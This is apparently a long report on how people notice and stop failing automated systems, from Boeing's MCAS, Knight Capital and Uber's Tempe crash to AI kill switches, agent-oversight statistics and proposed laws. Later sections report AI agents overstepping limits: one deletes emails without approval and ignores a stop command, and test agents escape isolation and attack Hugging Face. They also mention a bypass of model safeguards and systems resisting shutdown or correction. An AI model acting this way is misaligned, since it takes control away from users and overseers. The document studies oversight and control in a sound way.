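Some analysts complained that they couldn't visit Halden or interview the operators, as they normally would. Others doubted that European crews were a fair test of American expertise. The American study addressed both objections, and its teams visited the plant and interviewed its staff. Forester and colleagues report that the two studies largely agreed about the methods' strengths and weaknesses.

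A more serious criticism is that the researchers staged the accidents to be difficult. Several combined faults that would rarely occur together, and some had stricter deadlines than an ordinary risk assessment would use. The researchers accept this, but they wanted some crews to fail because tasks that every crew completes can't test a method that predicts 0.001 for everything. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* warns against using the failure rates as estimates for real plants. For example, seven failures in ten doesn't mean that 70% of crews would fail in a real loss of feedwater. But the analysts knew about the extra faults and the deadlines beforehand, so the difficulty doesn't excuse the predictions that were too low.

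Crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. A crew on a quiet night shift may take longer to notice the first sign, or may dismiss it as a faulty sensor. Simulator results therefore probably overstate how well real crews notice a danger, especially when the first sign is faint. Knowing in advance matters less once dozens of alarms have sounded.

The missing cost of stopping is harder to correct for, and neither study could measure how much a real cost would delay a crew. In the Halden study, seven crews were late even though starting early would have cost them nothing, and adding a real cost would hardly have made them faster. On the other hand, fear of a real accident might have made them more willing to act on their doubts about the gauges. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

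Operators in the two studies sometimes followed a procedure exactly even when they understood that this worked against their goal, for example by waiting for conditions to worsen until they met a written criterion. The researchers suggest that following the procedure this way saves mental effort under stress. The tendency might also be stronger in a simulator, where operators may expect criticism for departing from a procedure. Either way, a deadline in minutes would help only if it were clearly written to apply even when the gauges looked acceptable.

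Comparisons within the experiments are more reliable than the absolute failure rates. The Halden crews were equally alert in both versions of the feed-and-bleed task, and faced no real consequences in either. Neither factor can therefore explain why no crew failed when the gauges worked, while seven failed when two gauges gave false readings and a pump distracted them.

### Collecting more data

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, but researchers considered 14 crews a large group for a simulator study. Routine training is a more practical source of data because operators already spend time in simulators every year. The NRC's SACADA database records how crews perform in this training, and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has built a similar collection called HuREX.

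Pooling many sessions can give much better figures for common steps, such as responding to an alarm or reading a gauge, but it helps less with rare decisions. Three hundred crews that trained on 30 different accidents provide only about ten observations of each, and an average across the accidents may fit none of them well. At Halden, changing two gauges and one pump raised the failure rate from zero to seven in ten. A database would have to record such details for every session, and trainers would have to stage the rare combinations often enough to count them. Training records also have the same gaps as the experiments.

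## People as the backup for automated machines

Crews in power plants and on oil rigs run the equipment and also have to stop it in an emergency. Other machines run by themselves, and the person overseeing them has little to do until something goes wrong. The designers of these machines have to make an assumption about how quickly that person will step in. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX airliner would respond in four seconds, Uber assumed that a test driver would always be watching the road, and the trading firm Knight Capital seems never to have considered the question.

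### Four seconds to stop a stabilizer

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down even when the nose wasn't too high.

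Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds later. To end the repeated movements, they had to use two cutout switches that disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor. After that they could move the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists what Boeing expected of pilots, based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They would easily recognise the unwanted movement, correct it immediately with the normal controls, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel of regulators, gives the timing as 1 second to recognise the problem and 3 seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27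 degrees a second, so it would move

$$0.27 \times 4 = 1.08 \text{ degrees}$$

before the pilot responded, which shouldn't have been hard to overcome.

Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly affected how safe the equipment had to be. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the assumption helped put the failure in the "major" category, two grades below "catastrophic". Certification guidance customarily allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. If Boeing had expected slow responses, it would probably have needed a design that didn't depend on one sensor.

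The panel found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which failure is coming and deliberately wait before correcting it. Manufacturers seem to have treated it as a prediction of how quickly airline pilots would respond on ordinary flights. The three-second part of the figure goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The panel also cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer to respond than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event.

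The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". CBS News dates the test data to 2012 and reports that the result appeared in six internal documents. At 0.27 degrees a second, 10 seconds would allow 2.7 degrees of stabilizer movement. The result comes from only one pilot, and Boeing later decided that 4 seconds was enough time to respond. But a test pilot in a simulator is probably quicker than an airline pilot who expects a routine flight.

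### The Ethiopian crew who restored the power

In its later simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor. In a real failure, the sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB criticised Boeing for not considering how pilots would choose a procedure when faced with these warnings.

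On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement with the switches on the control wheel but didn't fully reverse the last few, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches if this happened and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

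The same kind of failure occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. After two automatic nose-down movements, the crew discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them, which was the right response. But the captain had only partly reversed the first movement, so the aircraft still tended to descend and the crew had to keep pulling on the controls.

With the motor off, pilots could correct the stabilizer's position only by turning the hand wheel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that the wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and as the stabilizer moves further from its proper position. Boeing's engineering simulator didn't reproduce that resistance, so pilots who practised the procedure there couldn't have discovered how hard the wheel was to turn.

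About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric movements of the stabilizer, which suggests the crew had turned its motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the crew undid a correct shutdown, but apparently because they needed the motor to escape the position the cutout had left them in, and probably not because they misread the danger. People have a strong reason to reverse a stop that leaves a machine in a dangerous state. The panel recommended that the written procedure put more emphasis on straightening the stabilizer electrically before cutting the power.

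Investigators still disagree about the crew's part in the crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) names MCAS as the probable cause. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance mattered even more, and American and French investigators objected that the final report left out relevant evidence. The objection has some merit because the crew also left the engines near take-off power, which made the wheel harder to turn. But a design that depends on the pilots has to work even when they make such mistakes.

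### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the firm lost control of its order router on 1 August 2012.

A technician had installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new customer orders activated it. The code split each order into smaller ones and kept sending them, because it no longer received the count of shares already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

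Starting at 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error in the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, so nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to orders. Their monitoring program had no automatic alarms and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The program also fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the router.

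Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. No person can react that fast, but an automatic limit could have stopped the router almost immediately. A person could still have prevented most of the damage. If the loss also grew steadily, someone who disconnected the router after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

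Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Disconnecting the router, which carried about 1% of American share trading, would have cost money, but probably nowhere near $10 million a minute. The staff may not have known how fast they were losing money, because the monitoring program's figures were late and inaccurate.

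Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when another system mistakenly traded on test data. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send faulty orders.

### The test driver in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber expected the driver to watch the road with hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to take over if the software missed a hazard.

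The NTSB used the car's data and an inward-facing camera to reconstruct the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The car first detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, with the pedestrian in clear view ahead |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
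| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The delay gave the driver time to take over, but the system didn't alert the driver when it began. The software also wouldn't brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

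The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the crash in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation, Thatcham Research, found on a test track that the same model could avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

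The driver was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes, the driver looked down 23 times.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the car's first detection. The margin for avoiding the crash altogether was small. About 19 minutes earlier, the car's actual driver had taken 3 seconds to respond to an audible alert that the software was disengaging. That delay after the curve would have been too long, although someone who sees a person in the road may react faster.

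Until late 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events. It then gave both jobs to the driver, partly so that it could run more cars. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 drivers breaking its phone rules.

### Why watching is hard

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. Even people who try to pay attention find such machines difficult to monitor.

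In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment designed to resemble a radar operator's shift. People spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step each second, and pressed a key when it jumped two steps at once. The double jumps came 12 times every half hour. People missed about 15% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

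An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), which the NTSB cites, tested how well people supervise a machine. Volunteers did two simulated flying tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing. In a further experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the missed faults. This suggests that other tasks draw attention away from a machine that seems predictable.

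Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. Students flew simulated flights with accurate gauges, and some also had a computer that prompted them when they needed to act. When the computer gave no prompt for an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, an error of omission, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the computer also made errors of commission, following its recommendation about 65% of the time when it was wrong and the gauges contradicted it.

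These percentages are not human error probabilities for pilots or test drivers. The volunteers had little at stake, which may have made them less careful than professionals. On the other hand, the failures came every few minutes, whereas a reliable machine may run for weeks without one.

Rare failures also make it hard to learn from carelessness. Suppose a car needs its driver to take over once every 100 hours, and the driver looks away 34% of the time, regardless of what is happening on the road. On average, nearly 300 hours will pass before the car needs the driver while they are looking away, and until then looking away will seem harmless.

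A more reliable machine is still usually safer, but the gain can be smaller than the machine's reliability alone suggests. Suppose engineers make a machine ten times as reliable, and its supervisor then misses 67% of failures instead of 18%. These miss rates come from the 1993 experiment and are used here only as an illustration. The chance of an uncorrected failure is the chance that the machine fails multiplied by the chance that the supervisor misses it, so uncorrected failures become only about 2.7 times rarer. An analyst who kept the old miss rate would overstate the improvement nearly fourfold.

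### People who stopped the machine

On the flight before Lion Air 610, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty reading. According to the NTSB, they countered several nose-down movements, realised that the stabilizer was moving by itself, and used the cutout switches to turn off its motor. The captain then turned the motor back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it off again. The crew adjusted the stabilizer with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

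This crew had the same warnings as the crews who crashed, so the failure was survivable. Indonesia's final report mentions a third pilot in the cockpit, who may have helped them. Restoring the power tested and confirmed their diagnosis, although the same action probably doomed the Ethiopian flight.

Three crews faced this failure and two crashed. The NRC's statistical method would give a failure probability of about 0.63. Three flights are too few for a precise estimate, and the second Lion Air crew might have done better with a fuller warning. The NTSB wrote that the first captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but it didn't mention a report about the stabilizer. Still, two crashes in three flights are very hard to reconcile with an assessment that assumed crews would respond promptly and correctly.

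Uber's test drivers also had successes. Its cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and drivers said they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in automatic mode across all its test sites. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. This suggests that the software and drivers together usually avoided causing crashes. But the figures don't show how often a driver had to intervene, so they can't be used to calculate the drivers' success rate.

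The successful Lion Air crew and the Tempe driver who responded to the earlier alert had clear signs that the automation needed attention. The crew also had time to try something, watch the result and try again. In the Tempe crash, the driver had no signal until 0.2 seconds before impact.

### How the rules changed

Aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. The safety issues in the FAA's review (2022) included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it moved the stabilizer. The new MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can move the stabilizer only as far as pilots can counteract with the control column. These changes help mainly by making it less important for pilots to respond quickly.

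The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers account for every alert that a failure might set off, and to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted response times based on scientific studies that include the effect of surprise. In December 2020, Congress told the FAA to require realistic pilot response times in assessments of significant design changes.

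Besides using a realistic average response time, a rule has to specify how slow a pilot the design must allow for. If the median were 4 seconds and response times had the spread of 0.7 used in earlier examples, about 1 pilot in 20 would take more than 12 seconds.

In US share trading, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, was already in force when Knight failed. It requires brokers to have controls that block duplicate or otherwise erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that it complied. The reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

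After the Knight failure, American exchanges began to offer kill switches that let a firm cancel its orders and block new ones. European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. The firms' monitoring systems must also produce alerts within five seconds of a problem. Cancelling waiting orders wouldn't have been enough at Knight, because its router kept sending new ones. A kill switch still depends on a person unless the firm connects it to an automatic limit.

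At first, most changes to the testing of self-driving cars came from Uber itself. It resumed testing in December 2018 with two people per car again, Volvo's emergency braking on, and the one-second delay removed. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to make companies submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, before testing on public roads, and to check their plans for monitoring drivers.

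Uber also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Just before the Tempe crash, the driver looked down for only about five seconds, so a chime might have come too late. But the system would very probably have detected the 26.5-second glance on the same road about 23 minutes earlier.

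## What stopping an AI system asks of people

Before an AI system can be stopped, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, work out which system is responsible and decide to stop it. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes a local cutoff as probably trivial in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*: "You literally unplug a cable." Somebody then has to keep the system off until it is safe to restart. In a reactor control room, one crew does all of this, but with AI the steps may fall to people in different organisations who have never spoken to each other.

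### Who holds each switch

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. People can stop it at several levels, and Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that whoever controls the switch need not be the company that developed the AI. The main levels are roughly these:

| Level | Who can stop it | Who is likely to notice trouble | What else stops |
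|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its user | The user, if watching | The rest of that task |
| A company's service | Staff at the company that runs the model | Monitoring staff, customers or outside researchers | Every customer's work with that model |
| A data centre | The operator of the building or the cloud service | Staff may see unusual traffic, but usually not what a model is doing | Everything else on the same machines |
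| A government order | An official, acting through the companies above | Companies, victims or security agencies that tell the official | Whatever the order covers |

At each level down the table, the person who can stop the system generally knows less about it, and stopping it does more damage. A data centre's staff could cut the power to a misbehaving agent, but it probably looks to them like any other customer's program. They would need a call from someone who knew which machines to turn off, and a reason to believe the caller.

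Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official would have to find out before ordering a stop: where the trouble is coming from, what the least disruptive way to end it is, who controls that switch, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Finding the answers takes time during an emergency, although a government could prepare a list of contacts beforehand.

### Users who supervise an agent

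Many AI agents ask for permission before they change files or run commands, so their users decide many times a day whether to stop a single action. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of these requests. This figure doesn't show how many requests they read, because most requests are harmless and a careful user might also approve 93% of them. But somebody who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

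*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) also describes how habits change with experience. A turn here is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but users often interrupt for reasons other than safety, such as to add a detail or because they've changed their minds. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. Stepping in also works only if the user is watching, and the vigilance experiments in the previous section suggest that people watch poorly when failures are rare.

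Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and few users are likely to watch the screen for that long.

None of these figures gives the chance that a user catches a harmful action. To measure that, a researcher would have to plant harmful actions among ordinary ones and count how many the users stopped. Anthropic has published error rates for an automatic reviewer that can approve or block Claude Code's actions in the user's place. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It is probably safer than a user who approves everything and less safe than one who reads everything, but how it compares with a typical user is unknown.

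Even a user who notices the trouble at once may not be able to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described asking an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them without waiting. Yue saw this on her phone, quickly understood the problem and told it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was using to shut it down. Her message failed because it went through the agent she was trying to stop. Salem's trip button, by contrast, worked through a different release device from the one that had jammed.

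### The June withdrawal

Two events in the summer of 2026 tested people who were further removed from the agent. The first was a government order. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards on dangerous subjects such as hacking. A small group of security organisations received Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a second model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The article cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes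 to do this.

Employees of one company noticed the problem, officials made the decision, and another company carried it out. They disagreed about what the problem was. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government disclosed no specific finding. The directive is unpublished, so outsiders can't judge whether the evidence justified it.

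Carrying out the order seems to have been the easy part, since a company can evidently withdraw a model from all its users within hours when it has to. But the order was aimed at only some users, and the only way Anthropic could comply in time was to cut off everyone. A way to separate users by nationality, built beforehand, would have made the stop much less disruptive.

Anthropic restored access in stages and brought Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the bypass. This is a reasonable model for the fifth step, because the system stayed off until Anthropic had fixed the fault that led to the stop. It is harder to judge whether the stop was worth it, because no accident was in progress and nobody can point to harm that it prevented.

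### The July intrusion

The second event began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks with some of their safeguards reduced. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI first described a single system. Perez recounts that later investigations found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

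Hugging Face's security staff, helped by the company's AI agents, detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

At Davis-Besse, the supervisor knew about the danger and had the means to act but chose to wait. By contrast, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but could only protect its own systems, and OpenAI controlled the agents but took four days to connect them with the break-in. If the agents had attacked a business without a good security team, perhaps nobody would have noticed until much later.

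This is more worrying because it happened during a test of cyberattacks. The people running such a test, like simulator crews, have good reason to expect trouble, yet the victim noticed it first. We can't tell from one event how often this would happen, and OpenAI has said it is strengthening the protections around its tests. Still, relying on a victim to raise the alarm is much worse than having the company that can stop the system detect the problem itself.

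### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for stopping "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. Under Article 14(4)(e), suppliers must let a human overseer interrupt these systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves them in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it poses a serious enough risk. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

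Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence they need and when the system may start again. The first criticism is a little harsh, since the overseer must at least have authority. The other two seem right. For example, an overseer can't learn from the Act whether an odd result is serious enough to justify pressing the stop button. Many agents, including most programming assistants, also probably don't count as high-risk under the Act.

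No public authority can press the stop button described in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but the European Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to companies whose AI system took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. They would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model, cut off its users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

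In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

Before ordering a stop, the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

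- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It behaves in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The second condition would often be met too late, because the stop is supposed to prevent those deaths. The fourth could be met almost every day, since read literally it includes an agent that tidies the wrong folder. The Secretary's action would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a national shutdown for such a minor error. But the bill sets no standard of proof for any of the four conditions, so the decision could depend on how cautious or nervous the official is, and could come anywhere from after a disaster to on very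 little evidence.

The bill's timing is also uneven. A company that appealed within 48 hours would have to obey the order in the meantime, and the Secretary would have five days to rule, which suits an emergency. But companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, so a Secretary who relied on their reports could learn of it two weeks after the company did.

The bill would require a company to have equipment that can stop the system, but not to hold drills or give anyone at the company authority to use the equipment. On the Deepwater Horizon, people argued during the emergency over who could disconnect the rig, and a company with a working kill switch could have the same argument. The bill also leaves open when a system may restart after an order to stop.

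It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the July intrusion. The drafters probably had other dangers in mind, since the bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, although Broadband Breakfast presents the intrusion as the reason for the bill. The bill concerns systems that a company makes available to others, and one of the OpenAI models was unreleased. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A regulator could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had left it, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. It would be safer to settle in the bill's text whether such incidents are covered than to do so during an emergency.

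Two other bills followed in September, according to *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and guidelines for controlling agents. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September.

On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that revived the idea of a kill switch, which had been part of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order told state agencies to recommend shutoff mechanisms by 16 November (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*), but it didn't create a power to stop anything. Newsom also named four outside experts to advise on the recommendations. Another proposal under consideration would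 place independent reviewers inside AI companies (*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026).

The recommendations Newsom released on 18 November include letting state officials order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). These proposals would need further action to take effect. "Dangerous" would also need a much more exact definition for two officials with the same evidence to reach the same decision. The reviewers could matter more than the shutdown power, because they might notice problems that officials would otherwise learn about from the news.

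Federal law might also limit what California can do. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a separate bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from adding new duties for AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. According to a summary one of its sponsors published on 19 November, states could keep laws that offer stronger protections.

Other governments have taken different approaches. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. One objection, quoted in the title, is that a country acting alone would still face systems built in the US. In Vietnam, companies must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can also require a suspension. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate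 an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. So many officials have this power that each may expect another to use it.

Perez compared 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only the EU, Korean and Vietnamese laws provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The others mostly suspend a service or restrict its use. The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit the companies to delaying or withholding a dangerous model, but Perez found none that provides for halting one already in use. The June withdrawal used export controls, which the government had designed for a different purpose.

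### How often anybody stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happened in past incidents, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez set 80 aside to develop the questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them separately for the other 1,400. In 187 of these, AI turned out to be incidental to the harm. The remaining 1,213 ended as follows:

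| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| No stop: one was possible, but nobody had the legal authority to carry it out or require it | 506 |
| No stop: the technology for one didn't exist yet | 126 |
| No stop: one was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A company or other private organisation stopped the system | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
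| A cutoff inside the system worked in real time | 32 |

Nobody stopped the system in 972 cases, or 80%. In 632 of these, people lacked the means or the authority to stop it, and in the other 340 somebody could have stopped it but didn't. Perez judged that every incident could in principle have been stopped, which seems optimistic because the catalogue includes car crashes.

A stop was available in about 580 incidents, and nobody used it in 340 of them (59%). Those 340 cases are the closest thing in the study to human failures. The 59% is not a human error probability, and the true failure rate could be far lower, because the database collects things that went wrong. Somebody who stops an AI system early enough to prevent any harm will usually leave no record.

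The coding is also uncertain. In about 80% of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Corrected for chance, their agreement on feasibility was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The split between 340 and 632 therefore depends on judgements the models often disagreed on. Perez settled the disagreements with rules fixed beforehand and decided the hardest cases personally. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed 5.

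What counts as a stop isn't always clear either. A shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one running into a small child, and Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over. But the 241 stops include Uber's suspension of its tests after the Tempe death and the grounding of the 737 MAX after two crashes. Perhaps the difference is that more people were still at risk in those cases, though other children at the mall were presumably at risk too.

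The finding that legal authority was usually missing should also be read with care, because Perez's rules treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, and such cases make up much of the database. The opposite holds for agents, which Perez defines broadly enough to include self-driving cars and patrol robots. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agent incidents in which a stop was possible but absent. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, too few to say much about the agents people now use at work.

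Somebody stopped the system in 32% of the incidents involving agents and in 18% of those involving systems that didn't act by themselves. Perhaps people watch agents more closely, or agents cause harm that is harder to ignore. Only two incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and a chatbot that kept raising the same political subject in 2025 after its operators first tried to correct it. The data end before the July intrusion, so they provide little evidence about the kind of system that the new laws are meant to stop.

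### Why a company might leave a system running

The 340 unused stops could have many causes, and the coding doesn't separate people who never noticed from people who noticed and carried on. Companies have reasons to carry on. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs.

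The company bears the cost of stopping, while much of the harm of continuing may fall on somebody else, as with the platforms that kept pumping oil towards Piper Alpha. In the July intrusion, the victim was another business. A company that pauses its service also loses customers to rivals that haven't paused, and those customers may not return. An engineer may have nothing to explain if they leave the service up, but they will have to explain themselves the next morning if they take it down for a false alarm.

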